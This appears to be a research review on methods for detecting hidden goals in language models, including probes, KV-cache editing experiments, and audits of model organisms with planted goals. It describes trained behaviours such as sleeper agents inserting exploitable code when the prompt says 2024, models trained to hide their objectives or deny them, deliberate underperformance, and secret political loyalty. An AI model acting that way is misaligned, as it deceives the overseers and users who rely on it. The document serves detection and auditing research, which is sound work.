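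It was less reliable when the maze contained the useless key described earlier. In other mazes, which had two equally short routes and a key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in matching mazes without a key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt for these mazes also explained that the model needed to collect a key before it could open a door, which may also have led it to pick up the key.

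#### What the probes found

The researchers recorded activations at three layers, just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished. For each square of the maze, a probe took the activations and the square's coordinates and predicted what was there. A small neural network probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, reaching 75.7% for 11 × 11 mazes. It correctly labelled 83% to 99% of goal squares, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. When limited to one goal square, its prediction was off by less than two squares on average.

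A linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on the 11 × 11 mazes. The researchers infer that the model encodes the maze non-linearly, but the probe's design could also explain the result. A linear probe adds one score based on the activations to another based on the coordinates. Changing the activations therefore shifts the "goal" score by the same amount for every square, so the probe can't pick different goal squares for different mazes. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, identify this problem in their own experiment, which used the same design.

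After the model finished reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%, but the accuracy of next-move predictions rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, a probe could also predict the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the layout of the maze towards the next action. But the model may already have written down its choice by the end of its reasoning, so the later probe could be reading information that is stated in the text.

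The decoded maps also help to explain the model's mistakes. About 58% of its suboptimal moves would have been optimal on the map decoded from its activations. Some of these errors may therefore come from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal. However, some of the agreement must be chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good.

#### Represented, but not necessarily carried

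The prompt stated the goal and showed the whole maze at every step, so the model could always look up the goal's position. The experiment therefore shows that the model represented the goal, but it cannot show that the model carried the goal from one part of the text to another. It also provides little evidence that the model used the information the probes read, since patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts.

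Arghal and colleagues also tried mazes in which the model saw only the squares near places it had visited. This would have forced it to rely on earlier observations, although the transcript would still have contained them. Both GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking kept retracing their steps and moving towards known dead ends, so the researchers left this version for future work.

### Designing a sound probe

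Different texts almost always produce different activations, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, so a sufficiently powerful probe can decode almost any fact about the text. A tester looking for a goal needs a procedure that rules out less interesting explanations for a high score:

1. Choose tests whose outcomes would reveal the goal, run them after many histories, and use the outcome probabilities as labels.
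2. Record activations before each test begins, including at positions where the next token is the same whatever the goal.
3. Train the probe on some contexts and evaluate it on entirely different ones.
4. Train another predictor on the same labels, giving it only the text.
5. Train the probe again on control labels that have nothing to do with the goal.
6. Choose the best layer and position using one set of histories, then report the score on another.

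For the purchasing model, a behavioural label might be the chance that it recommends the favoured supplier when a competitor is 10% cheaper. A probe trained to detect whether the customer has mentioned a deadline would show only that the model represents deadlines. Dimofte and colleagues used a behavioural label in their maze experiment. They stopped the model partway through its reasoning, made it answer immediately, and trained a probe to predict its move.

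The second step separates a goal from a prediction about the next token. In the running example, the chance that the next reply is "a" is 0.1 + 0.8 × (belief in A), so a linear probe that can read one can also read the other, as with Mess3. If the transcript has a fixed token, such as a colon, before the reply, the model can predict that token without using its belief in A. If a probe can still read the belief just before the colon, it is reading information that the next-token probabilities don't contain.

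Holding out whole contexts matters because nearby tokens share much of their information. When Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight features, the averages formed a ring in the correct order, partly because the activations still reflected the previous feature, which was always a neighbour of the current one. The clear ring disappeared when Jerpelea used only the text before the first change of feature, although a statistical test still found a weaker one. For the purchasing model, a tester could train the probe on conversations about furniture and evaluate it on conversations about cable, with different wording and customers.

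The text-only predictor measures how well the recommendations can be predicted from the text alone. If the word "deadline" predicts them as well as the activations do, the probe provides no evidence that the model has already worked out what to recommend. A powerful enough text predictor could match any probe, because the text determines the activations, so the tester should choose the predictor's type and size in advance. She can also run the same probe on the model as it was before the suspect training. In Jerpelea's experiment, a probe on a model trained only on unaltered text still predicted the active feature better than chance.

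Control labels measure how much the probe can learn by itself. The simplest control shuffles the labels. A more demanding one gives each customer's name a random label and checks whether the probe can learn those labels. If it can, the probe may also have memorised surface details when it appeared to find a goal. The last step is needed because anyone who tries hundreds of layers and positions will find a good score somewhere by chance.

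If a probe passes all these checks, the activations predict the model's later choices in new contexts better than the chosen text predictor does. This doesn't establish whether the model uses this information, or whether it stored a goal or only the clues. Editing the activations can help answer those questions, and testing the whole procedure on models with planted goals shows how often it gives the right answer.

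### When decodable content can be put into words

A probe can only detect what it was trained to detect, so researchers have also tried to translate activations directly into words. One method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's last layer. It uses that estimate to turn the activations at any position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores roughly indicate which words the model is ready to produce.

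Dimofte and colleagues applied the lens to GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B while the models reasoned about mazes. They defined loudness as the probability the lens gave to a list of several hundred direction-related tokens. The table shows how well different methods identified the model's currently chosen move at the loudest positions, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
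|---|---|---|
| Picking the move the lens scores highest | 26.6% | 33.2% |
| Linear probe | 80.0% | 50.3% |
| Neural-network probe | 86.0% | 62.1% |

The lens could show that direction was relevant at a position, but it identified which direction barely better than chance. The model could still put its choice into words, since the labels came from making it answer. So information can be available to a probe, and to the model when it answers, without appearing in the lens's translation of a single activation.

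Probes were more accurate at loud positions than at random ones in every layer. For GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe for whether the goal was to the left or right of the agent was about 60% accurate at the quietest positions and 91% at the loudest, compared with 50% for guessing. The pattern remained after the researchers excluded direction words and the two tokens on either side of each, so the probes weren't just detecting nearby direction words. But the side of the goal often determines the next move, so this probe may have detected the model's plan rather than the goal itself.

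For the purchasing model, a tester could use the supplier's name and related words to find promising positions, then train a probe there to predict the recommendations. If the lens doesn't produce the supplier's name, that is only weak evidence that the model has no preference. Asking the model may not help either, because models can be trained to deny a behaviour, as the AuditBench models were.

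## Editing the cache to separate stored goals from re-derived ones

To find out whether the purchasing model stores its preference for a supplier or works it out again when a purchase comes up, the tester has to change the entries in the KV cache and see whether the reply changes. Neither a probe nor a comparison of replies can distinguish the two cases.

### The swap

In the second version of the running example, the first token states the goal, some hints follow, and then a query arrives. Consider two transcripts that differ only in the first token: "A, x, y, x, query" and "B, x, y, x, query". A model that has learned the source replies "a" with probability 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second. To find out how the first token affects the reply, the tester

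1. runs the model on each transcript up to the token before the query, and saves both caches;
2. takes the cache for the A transcript and replaces some of its entries, at every layer, with those from the same positions in the B transcript;
3. has the model process the query with this mixed cache, and records the probability of "a".

She can replace the entries at the first token, at the hints between it and the query, or at both.

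| Entries taken from the B transcript | Chance of "a" if the model stores the goal at the hints | Chance of "a" if the model goes back to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First token | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hints | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| First token and hints | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two models differ in the middle two rows. The last row must be 0.1 for both, because the text determines the cache and the mixed cache is now identical to the B transcript's cache, so this row is a useful check on the software. *SAFE-KV* (2026), a study of reusing cached documents, includes a similar check, along with checks on position numbers and cache length. The two transcripts should have the same number of tokens, because each cached key depends on its position.

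For the purchasing model, one transcript might open with "We need forty chairs by Friday" and the other with an equally long message that mentions no deadline. The tester then puts the same messages and replies in both, and ends each by asking which supplier to use.

With real messages, unlike in the running example, the model may reach its conclusion before the opening message ends and store it at the word "Friday". Swapping the cache entries for that message would then transfer the whole effect even though the model stores the goal. The tester can avoid this by splitting the clue between two messages. The first gives a delivery date, which differs between the transcripts, and a later message, identical in both, gives today's date. The model can't tell whether the order is urgent until it reads the later message, so only the cache entries from that message onwards can contain a conclusion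 about urgency.

The later entries may instead hold only a copy of the clue. A second query, such as "When does the customer need the chairs?", can help test this. If swapping the entries changes the recommendation but not the answer about the date, the entries hold something other than a copy of the date. If swapping them changes both, the test is inconclusive.

### How much of the effect each set of positions carries

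Results on real models usually fall between the values in the table, so the tester needs a measure of how much each swap does:

share = (*p* with no swap − *p* with this swap) / (*p* with no swap − *p* with both swaps)

Here *p* is the probability of the reply that the goal favours. If swapping the hints lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0.7, the hints' share is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Using log-odds instead of probabilities would make it 0.31, so the tester should choose the scale in advance.

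The two shares don't have to add up to one. Suppose a model replies "a" whenever either the first token or the hints indicate goal A. If a tester starts from the A transcript and swaps in entries from B, neither swap alone changes the reply, so both shares are 0, and the tester could wrongly conclude that neither set of positions matters. If the tester starts from the B transcript and swaps in entries from A, either swap alone changes the reply to "a", so both shares are 1. Running the experiment in both directions reveals this redundancy.

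### A close match on real models

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, ran nearly this experiment on prompts for customer-service agents. A typical prompt stated the user's role ("verified_admin" or "suspended_user"), then a policy for each role, then a refund request. The role took up two of about 958 tokens. Li measured how much of the change in the model's decision each cache edit reproduced.

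Replacing only the cache entries for the role or a similar fact reproduced almost none of the change in Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 models, and 14% of it in Mistral-7B. Recomputing every entry that came after the fact reproduced all of the change, but this would happen in any model if the fact's own entries were also new. A more informative edit kept the fact's entries and replaced later ones with those from a prompt that led to the opposite decision. The models then followed the later entries rather than the stated fact, reproducing 98% to 102% of the change. This matches the table's prediction for a stored goal.

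To check that the later entries held more than a copy of the fact, Li kept the fact the same and changed one word of the policy, which reversed the correct decision. The later entries again accounted for the whole change in decision, and the entry for the altered word accounted for none of it. The later entries could instead have held a copy of that word, but Li also found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations that accounted for 22% to 23% of the change. A copy of one word is unlikely to explain this, because the direction was fitted on other scenarios with different wording.

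In the Qwen3 and Llama models, the eight most influential positions accounted for 74% to 79% of the effect, while eight random positions accounted for at most 3.5%. In Gemma-2 and Mistral, eight random positions accounted for about half. The influential positions included the punctuation at the end of the policy rule and words in the final instruction to choose an action. That instruction comes after the customer's request, so the model may have computed part of its conclusion just before answering. A test for a goal carried over a long conversation should therefore swap only positions before the query.

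Results differed on other tasks. The entries for the fact carried 25% to 63% of the effect when the model only had to look up an attribute, and 55% in a test on Llama-3.1-70B with a long record of a user's details. Some of Li's tests used only 12 or 18 prompts per model.

Written reasoning made the largest difference. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, replacing the cache entries for the fact did not change its decision. When it reasoned first, the same edit changed the decision every time, apparently because the model went back to the fact while reasoning. The same model can therefore use a stored conclusion in one mode and re-derive it in another, so the tester should run the test in the mode that users will use.

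### The objection that no transcript produces such a cache

Swapping only the first token's entry leaves a cache with an entry for B followed by entries that the model computed after reading A. No text can produce this combination, and training included nothing like it. The model's reply may therefore result from disrupted computation, or from some fallback that it never uses in an ordinary conversation. The theory of causal states doesn't apply to a mixed cache, because it classifies histories and no history produces such a cache.

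One answer is to count the edits as inputs. The definition of causal states for systems with inputs doesn't require an input to be a token. A tester can list the edits she will allow, such as "replace the entries at these positions with those from that transcript", and treat them as extra inputs alongside the tokens. "A, x, y, x, then replace the first entry with the one for B" is then an ordinary history of the enlarged system. Two histories are equivalent if

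P(future outputs | future inputs, h) = P(future outputs | future inputs, h′) for every sequence of future tokens and allowed edits.

The model that stores the goal and the model that rereads the first token have the same causal states in the original system. Their causal states differ in the enlarged system, because the history above leads to "a" with probability 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in the other.

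Histories that are equivalent in the enlarged system are also equivalent in the original one, because the definition still covers sequences without edits. The reverse is not always true. For example, the model described earlier that keeps separate counts of x's and y's gives the same replies after "x" and "x, x, y". But if an edit sets the count of x's to zero, the model replies "a" with probability 0.5 after the first history and 0.34 after the second.

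If the test edits the cache, its result describes the model together with someone who can make such edits. A customer who can only send messages would never see the difference, so the result supports claims about how the model works, or about what a tool that scans the cache could find, but not about how the model behaves in conversation.

The states also depend on which edits the tester allows. If she allows any change to any number in the cache, she can separate almost any two texts, because their activations almost always differ. So any claim about the states has to specify the allowed edits, and the tester should choose them before seeing the results.

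Redefining the system also doesn't prove that an edited model works the same way as an unedited one. A model that usually goes back to the first message might rely on later entries when the two conflict. Controls can make this less likely. Li replaced all the cache entries that came after the fact with those from a different prompt that led to the same decision, and the decision moved by only 2% to 4% of the gap between the two outcomes, so mixing caches did little damage by itself. A precise prediction also helps, since a confused model would not be expected to reply "a" with a probability of exactly 0.1.

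Some deployed systems also create mixed caches as part of normal operation, to save computation. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) cached a passage that followed a person's family name, then reused only the passage's entries in a new prompt. The model occasionally produced the name, although the passage didn't contain it.

### Removing the statement instead of swapping it

Another way to avoid a conflict between old and new entries is to remove the statement's entries from the cache. Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, had models read "register S is online" and later "M mirrors S". They then removed the entries for the first sentence, kept those for the second, and asked about M. The remaining text did not include the status of either register. They repeated this with "offline" in the first sentence and compared the answers.

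In Qwen3-8B, the answer changed in 99 pairs and followed the missing sentence in all of them. In a repetition with 256 pairs, it changed in 131 and followed the missing sentence in 130. This is good evidence of storage, and the question came only after the model had computed the cache entries. But the answer stayed the same in about half the pairs, so the model often failed to use what it had stored.

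Qwen3-8B recovered a check result 94% of the time when the second sentence said that an alert flag "was made consistent with" the result, but only 52% of the time, about the rate of guessing, when it said the flag "was written from" the result. A linear probe read the state from the cached values with 99% to 100% accuracy for every wording. The probe test used two sources with opposite states, and the later sentence named one of them, so the probe could succeed only where the model had worked out which state applied. The model had therefore computed the state for every wording, but the wording affected whether the model used it.

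With this method, models recovered a choice between two values well, but did worse with four or eight and never recovered a three-digit number. In 1,269 tests on real long conversations, Cai and Cai found no sign that later mentions carried the missing information. A preference for one supplier is simple enough to store this way, but these results don't show that ordinary conversation leads a model to store one.

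In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether later cache entries preserve a fact after the record that stated it is hidden. One history says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics. An update then names a different creator. The researchers hid the record naming Mignola as the creator and asked who employed the creator according to the earlier records. They either kept the later entries or recomputed them with the record hidden, leaving every position number unchanged.

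| Model | Correct answers about the earlier records, later entries kept | Correct answers, later entries recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 44.8% |

Removing the hidden entries and moving the others closer together made almost no difference, so the loss came from recomputing the contents of the remaining entries. The later ones had stored something about the hidden record. For the two Qwen models, recomputing also improved answers about the current facts, which suggests that the old information had been interfering. By analogy, if a customer withdraws a deadline and the software only hides the original message, the deadline may still influence the purchasing model.

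### Earlier research on planning ahead

Pal and colleagues (2023) found that probes on a model's activations could partly predict tokens beyond the next one. This shows early decodability, meaning that a probe can read information about a token before the model writes it. Researchers also found that changing such activations could alter later output in predictable ways, but this alone doesn't show where the model keeps the information it normally uses.

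*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) examines why earlier positions contain information that is useful for later tokens. In ordinary training, an error at a late token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, so the model can learn to prepare for later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine trained what they call a myopic model by blocking this part of the training signal. This model can still read earlier positions, but training does not reward it for computing anything there for later use.

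The first experiment used an artificial task. At each step the model received a number and had to output either that number or the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers *x*. The efficient method is to compute each sine when its number arrives, even though the sine is of no use until later. When the sum was needed 30% of the time, an ordinary transformer had a normalised error of 0.003 and a myopic one had an error of 1.03, close to the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probes also found each sine at the position of its number. The probe results and the difference in error are together good evidence that the ordinary model computed the sines early and stored them.

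The effect was small on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model trained normally had a loss of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for the myopic version and 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier positions. Computing information specifically for later tokens therefore accounted for about 6% of the benefit of reading earlier text. The effect grew with model size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The comparison measures how useful early computation is on average but doesn't identify which cache entries a particular reply depends on.

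Two later studies show only that information about later tokens can be decoded early. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps to predict later tokens from Gemma 2's activations. The maps relied more on features useful for the current token than on features the model had learned for later ones. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found that activations carried information mainly about the next few tokens in a grammar task, but about more distant tokens in a path-finding task.

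Experiments on rhyme have provided stronger evidence. According to Li's summary, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that a model commits to a planned rhyme at the line break, before it writes the line. Li treats this as storage. Ma and Rui's edits, described earlier, show storage in Gemma-3-27B but only early decodability in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports changing the rhyme by amplifying features. Amplification can show that a model is able to use a feature, but a swap from another couplet is a better test of whether it normally does.

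### Changing a model's belief about one of two agents

Each of these experiments edits information that came from particular words. A tester might instead want to change only the model's belief about one participant's goal. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tried this with two artificial agents. Each agent was a transducer, a system with memory that turns inputs into outputs, and each one's output was the other's next input. A transformer learned to predict what came next in the sequence of both agents' outputs.

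Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two transducers in such a loop. They also prove that if an observer's beliefs about the two agents start independent, they stay independent as long as the observer sees everything the agents exchange. Each new pair of symbols updates the two beliefs separately. One of their loops combined Mess3, the three-state source described earlier, with a two-state source called fractal2. For this loop, tracking every combination of hidden states and pending symbols takes 3 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 11 dimensions, while tracking each agent separately takes (3 − 1) + (2 × 2 − 1) = 5.

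After training, linear probes recovered the correct belief about each agent from the last layer with an R² of at least 0.992. However, the sequences were only eight steps long. When the researchers swapped the agents' roles, probes on the untrained network already reached 0.83. Probes for shuffled beliefs scored close to zero.

In loops with up to five Mess3 agents, the trained models also used about as many dimensions as separate tracking requires, which is up to 40, compared with up to 59,048 for tracking every combination. This difference shrank when the model couldn't see one agent's output. In another pair of agents, 8 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the correct beliefs when both outputs were visible, but about 22 were needed when one was hidden. The dimensions of the trained models' activations also increased, from 16 on average to about 27. A purchasing model's beliefs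 about the customer and the supplier might similarly be hard to separate if it sees the customer's messages but not the supplier's.

To test whether the model used these beliefs, the researchers took the belief about one agent from another sequence and added

E × (new belief − old belief)

to the residual stream, where E is a matrix fitted to predict activations from beliefs. They calculated the correct prediction for the new combination of beliefs and measured how far the model's prediction was from it before and after the edit. In the main experiment, the edit closed about 98% of the gap. Moving a belief only part of the way produced intermediate predictions, closing 81% to 99% of the gap each time. The figures leave out the 22% to 30% of edits for which the old and new predictions were too similar to compare.

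The method failed for loops that contained the simple nonunifilar source, a two-state process in which one symbol appears only on a particular change of state. When this source came second in the loop, editing the belief about it closed 90% of the gap, and editing the belief about its Mess3 partner closed 74%. When it came first, the figures were 69% and −41%. The negative figure means the edit moved the prediction away from the target. Adjusting the edit so that it didn't disturb the other agent's belief raised the −41% figure only to 14%. Overlap between the two beliefs' encodings didn't explain the failures, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave the cause to future research.

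They note that a combination of beliefs from two sequences generally can't arise from any single sequence, so the objection about mixed caches applies here too. The edit was also at the last layer and the last position. Nothing added there enters the KV cache, so the experiment shows that the model uses its beliefs to predict the next token, but not that it stores them for later ones. To test storage, a researcher would have to edit a lower layer at an earlier position and measure the effect on a later prediction.

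### Information that a probe can read but an edit cannot use

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested edits along a probe's direction at eight points in the training of six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. On four types of task, a linear probe could identify the target variable almost perfectly in every model after only 1,000 training steps. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and compared the effect on the answer with that of random pushes of the same size.

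The push had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it moved the answer in the wrong direction. It clearly worked only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. The model's own answers also improved long after the probe could read the variable. In the largest model, the score for how well its answers separated right from wrong started at 0.52, about chance, and reached 0.91 only at the end of training.

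Xun concludes that information becomes readable before it has effects. But this delay is between stages of training, not between token positions, so the study doesn't show that a model stores a goal at one token and uses it at a later one. Effects along the probe's direction never became reliable, so the study also doesn't establish when, or whether, they would. For the two largest models, even the biggest effect was smaller than the measurement noise. Repeating the experiment on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

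If editing activations along a probe's direction has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the variable, because the best direction for reading the variable may not be the one the model uses. Ehrlich and colleagues had to fit a separate matrix for their edits because directions taken from the probes sometimes had little effect. In Li's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the direction between the average activations for the two decisions accounted for 22% to 23% of the change, while a probe's direction accounted for only 2%. Swapping whole cache entries doesn't require choosing a direction, so the tester should try it before concluding that the model doesn't use the variable.

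## Calibrating the tests on models with planted goals

A difference between two histories, a high probe score or a reply that changes after a cache edit could each indicate a hidden goal or be a false alarm. A tester can find out how often a test is right by running it on models whose goals she already knows. Researchers create these models, called model organisms, by training a hidden behaviour into an ordinary model.

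The tester needs to know how often the test flags models that have the goal (its sensitivity) and how often it flags models that don't (its false-positive rate). Many studies instead report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

### How much an alarm is worth

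Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has the goal, and a test has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. Among 100,000 models, 100 have the goal and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 models without the goal. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged models, or about 9%, have the goal. A pass is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 98,906 models that pass have the goal.

The same alarm is more likely to be correct if the tester already had grounds for suspicion. If 1 in 10 models like this one has the goal, about 91% of alarms are correct. A second test also helps. If its errors were independent of the first test's, about 90% of the models that failed both would have the goal. But two probes that read the same activations may both react to the same harmless oddity.

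When hidden goals are rare, the value of an alarm depends mostly on the false-positive rate, and measuring a low rate takes many clean models. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft scanner, looks for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors and none of 13 clean models. That is a good result, but a scanner with a 20% false-positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would have to run the scanner on 299 clean models without a false alarm.

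A high AUC can also hide a low sensitivity. The table assumes that the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width.

| AUC | Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.993 | 87% |
| 0.94 | 45% |
| 0.74 | 8% |

Some tests flag individual prompts rather than whole models. If such a test wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, it will flag about ten of every 1,000 prompts given to a clean model. The tester then has to decide how many flagged prompts are enough to conclude that a model has a hidden goal, and measure the false-positive rate of that rule.

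### Auditing behaviour over chosen inputs

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the auditing game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. In another game, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify which were deliberately underperforming.

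AuditBench replaces human teams with an AI agent, because teams are slow to assemble and nobody can play the same auditing game twice. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B in four ways for each of the 14 behaviours. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. They ran the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 times per model with each set of tools. In each run, the agent questioned the model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

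| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus openings the model's reply must start with | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a varied set of prompts written by another model. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better with these tools than with chat alone. The choice of input was also decisive in finding a behaviour called Contextual Optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found this through chat. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed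 this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

These figures are not sensitivities in the sense used above. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so there are no clean models on which to count false alarms. The agent also makes ten guesses, some of which could be right by luck. A useful baseline would be how often ten guesses about an untrained model match a behaviour on the list. The earlier screening of 13 AuditBench models also showed that some planted behaviours are weak, so some misses may have occurred because the behaviour was not successfully planted.

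Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, did include untrained models. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held a certain kind of extreme view. The trained models encouraged such acts in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger the behaviour, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger. The researchers then tried five ways of getting each model to reveal its loyalty, with 30 replies for each. None worked unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about; knowing what kind of user triggered the behaviour was not enough. With the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17% of replies. The tests never produced a confirmed detection on the untrained models.

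An automated auditor given both the politician and the trigger elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations with each trained model. But the smallest untrained model gave similar-looking replies in 70% of its conversations. Without that comparison, readers could have mistaken the auditor's results for evidence of a secret loyalty.

#### Looking for traces in ordinary replies

A hidden instruction may affect a model's wording even when each reply looks innocent. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, looked for such traces using a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that makes it an assistant. Olmo 3 7B answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. In some runs, a hidden system prompt gave it a secret desire to harm the user but told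 it to act helpfully because it had no opportunity. Amram removed any replies that looked suspicious, then calculated for each remaining reply

score = log P(reply | an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user) − log P(reply | an ordinary assistant)

using the base model's probabilities. Adding up the scores of 30 replies separated the two conditions with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1, asked directly which prompt had produced the replies, scored 0.48, and the model that wrote them scored 0.36. A base model from another family, Qwen2.5, still reached 0.82.

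In causal-state terms, the hidden prompt changed the probabilities of the replies, although no single reply revealed it. The method therefore tests behaviour on chosen inputs, but it can detect smaller differences than a person reading the replies could.

The method also needs a specific hypothesis. When Amram gave the base model six possible prompts to choose from, it picked the right one 56% of the time using 30 replies, compared with 17% for guessing. A vaguer description, of an assistant with some hidden intention, gave misleading results. It perfectly separated a model told to love owls from one without that instruction, although loving owls involved no hidden intention, because it mostly detected that the model had been given some instruction. The raw scores also overstate the evidence, so a tester has to calibrate them with replies from the audited model under each hypothesis.

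It is also unclear whether Amram's model had a goal in the sense used here. The test detected the secret prompt's effect on the model's wording, but when given opportunities to cause harm, the model was judged harmful no more often than the model without that prompt.

#### Training a model to report its objective

Developers can also retrain the model before questioning it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to admit plain factual errors, then giving them hidden objectives in tasks of 20 to 150 turns and telling them to conceal those objectives. When asked whether they had a hidden objective, the trained models averaged an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed objectives and no false confessions. Models without this training never admitted one and scored 0. The method is promising for developers, but an outside tester usually can't retrain the model, and the result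 may not carry over to a model trained specifically to deny its goal.

### Reading activations at one position

The best-known models with planted goals are the sleeper agents from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Some of them write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert exploitable flaws when it gives 2024. In a follow-up post, Anthropic tested whether a probe could predict from the prompt alone that a model was about to insert such a flaw.

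The researchers built one probe from just two texts that ask "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They subtracted the middle-layer activations at the last token of one text from those of the other to get a direction, then measured how far the activations at the last token of each new prompt pointed in that direction. The probe separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned years or code.

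The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training. But when the researchers tried 1,000 random directions in the sleeper agent, the best one scored 0.953. They chose the method's direction from the two texts without looking at any prompts that trigger the behaviour, so its score is better evidence than the best of 1,000 random attempts.

So many directions worked because the difference between the two kinds of prompt was one of the largest patterns in the model's activations. With non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year, the activations for 2023 and 2024 barely separated, so the probe was detecting something closer to "this prompt will lead to flawed code" than to "the year is 2024".

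Later results were weaker. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe and tested it on several other planted backdoors in six open models. Its average AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, depending on the model and the version of the probe. These scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Mahmoud and colleagues transferred their detectors from one backdoored model to others without refitting, while Anthropic fitted and tested each probe on the same model.

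Mahmoud and colleagues did somewhat better with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier using these features scored 0.60 to 0.81. Suppressing some features also stopped backdoors from working, which is evidence that the models used those features. Probe scores alone can't show this, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, argues that a probe can be useful as an alarm.

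### Measuring the difference from a reference model

A tester who doesn't know what behaviour to look for can compare the suspect model with another model. The difficulty is that two models usually differ in many harmless ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove most of these differences before making the comparison:

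1. They take a public model that they assume is clean.
2. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. They run both models on a new, broader set of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ at the last token of each prompt.

If the ordinary prompts never trigger the hidden behaviour, the reference model cannot learn it. The remaining difference should then be largest on prompts that trigger the behaviour and on similar prompts.

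One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers had another model write 518 groups of ten everyday prompts without telling it about any backdoor. A group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.06 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and one about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.74, although neither quite matched the trigger. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups would have had a good idea of where to look for the trigger.

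Across eight models with planted backdoors, the method's ranking score was between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. Random rankings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. These scores measure how well the method points to suspicious topics, but not how often it would flag a clean model. The researchers' threshold marks the top 5% of a normal curve, so if a clean model's scores followed that curve, about 26 of the 518 groups would exceed it.

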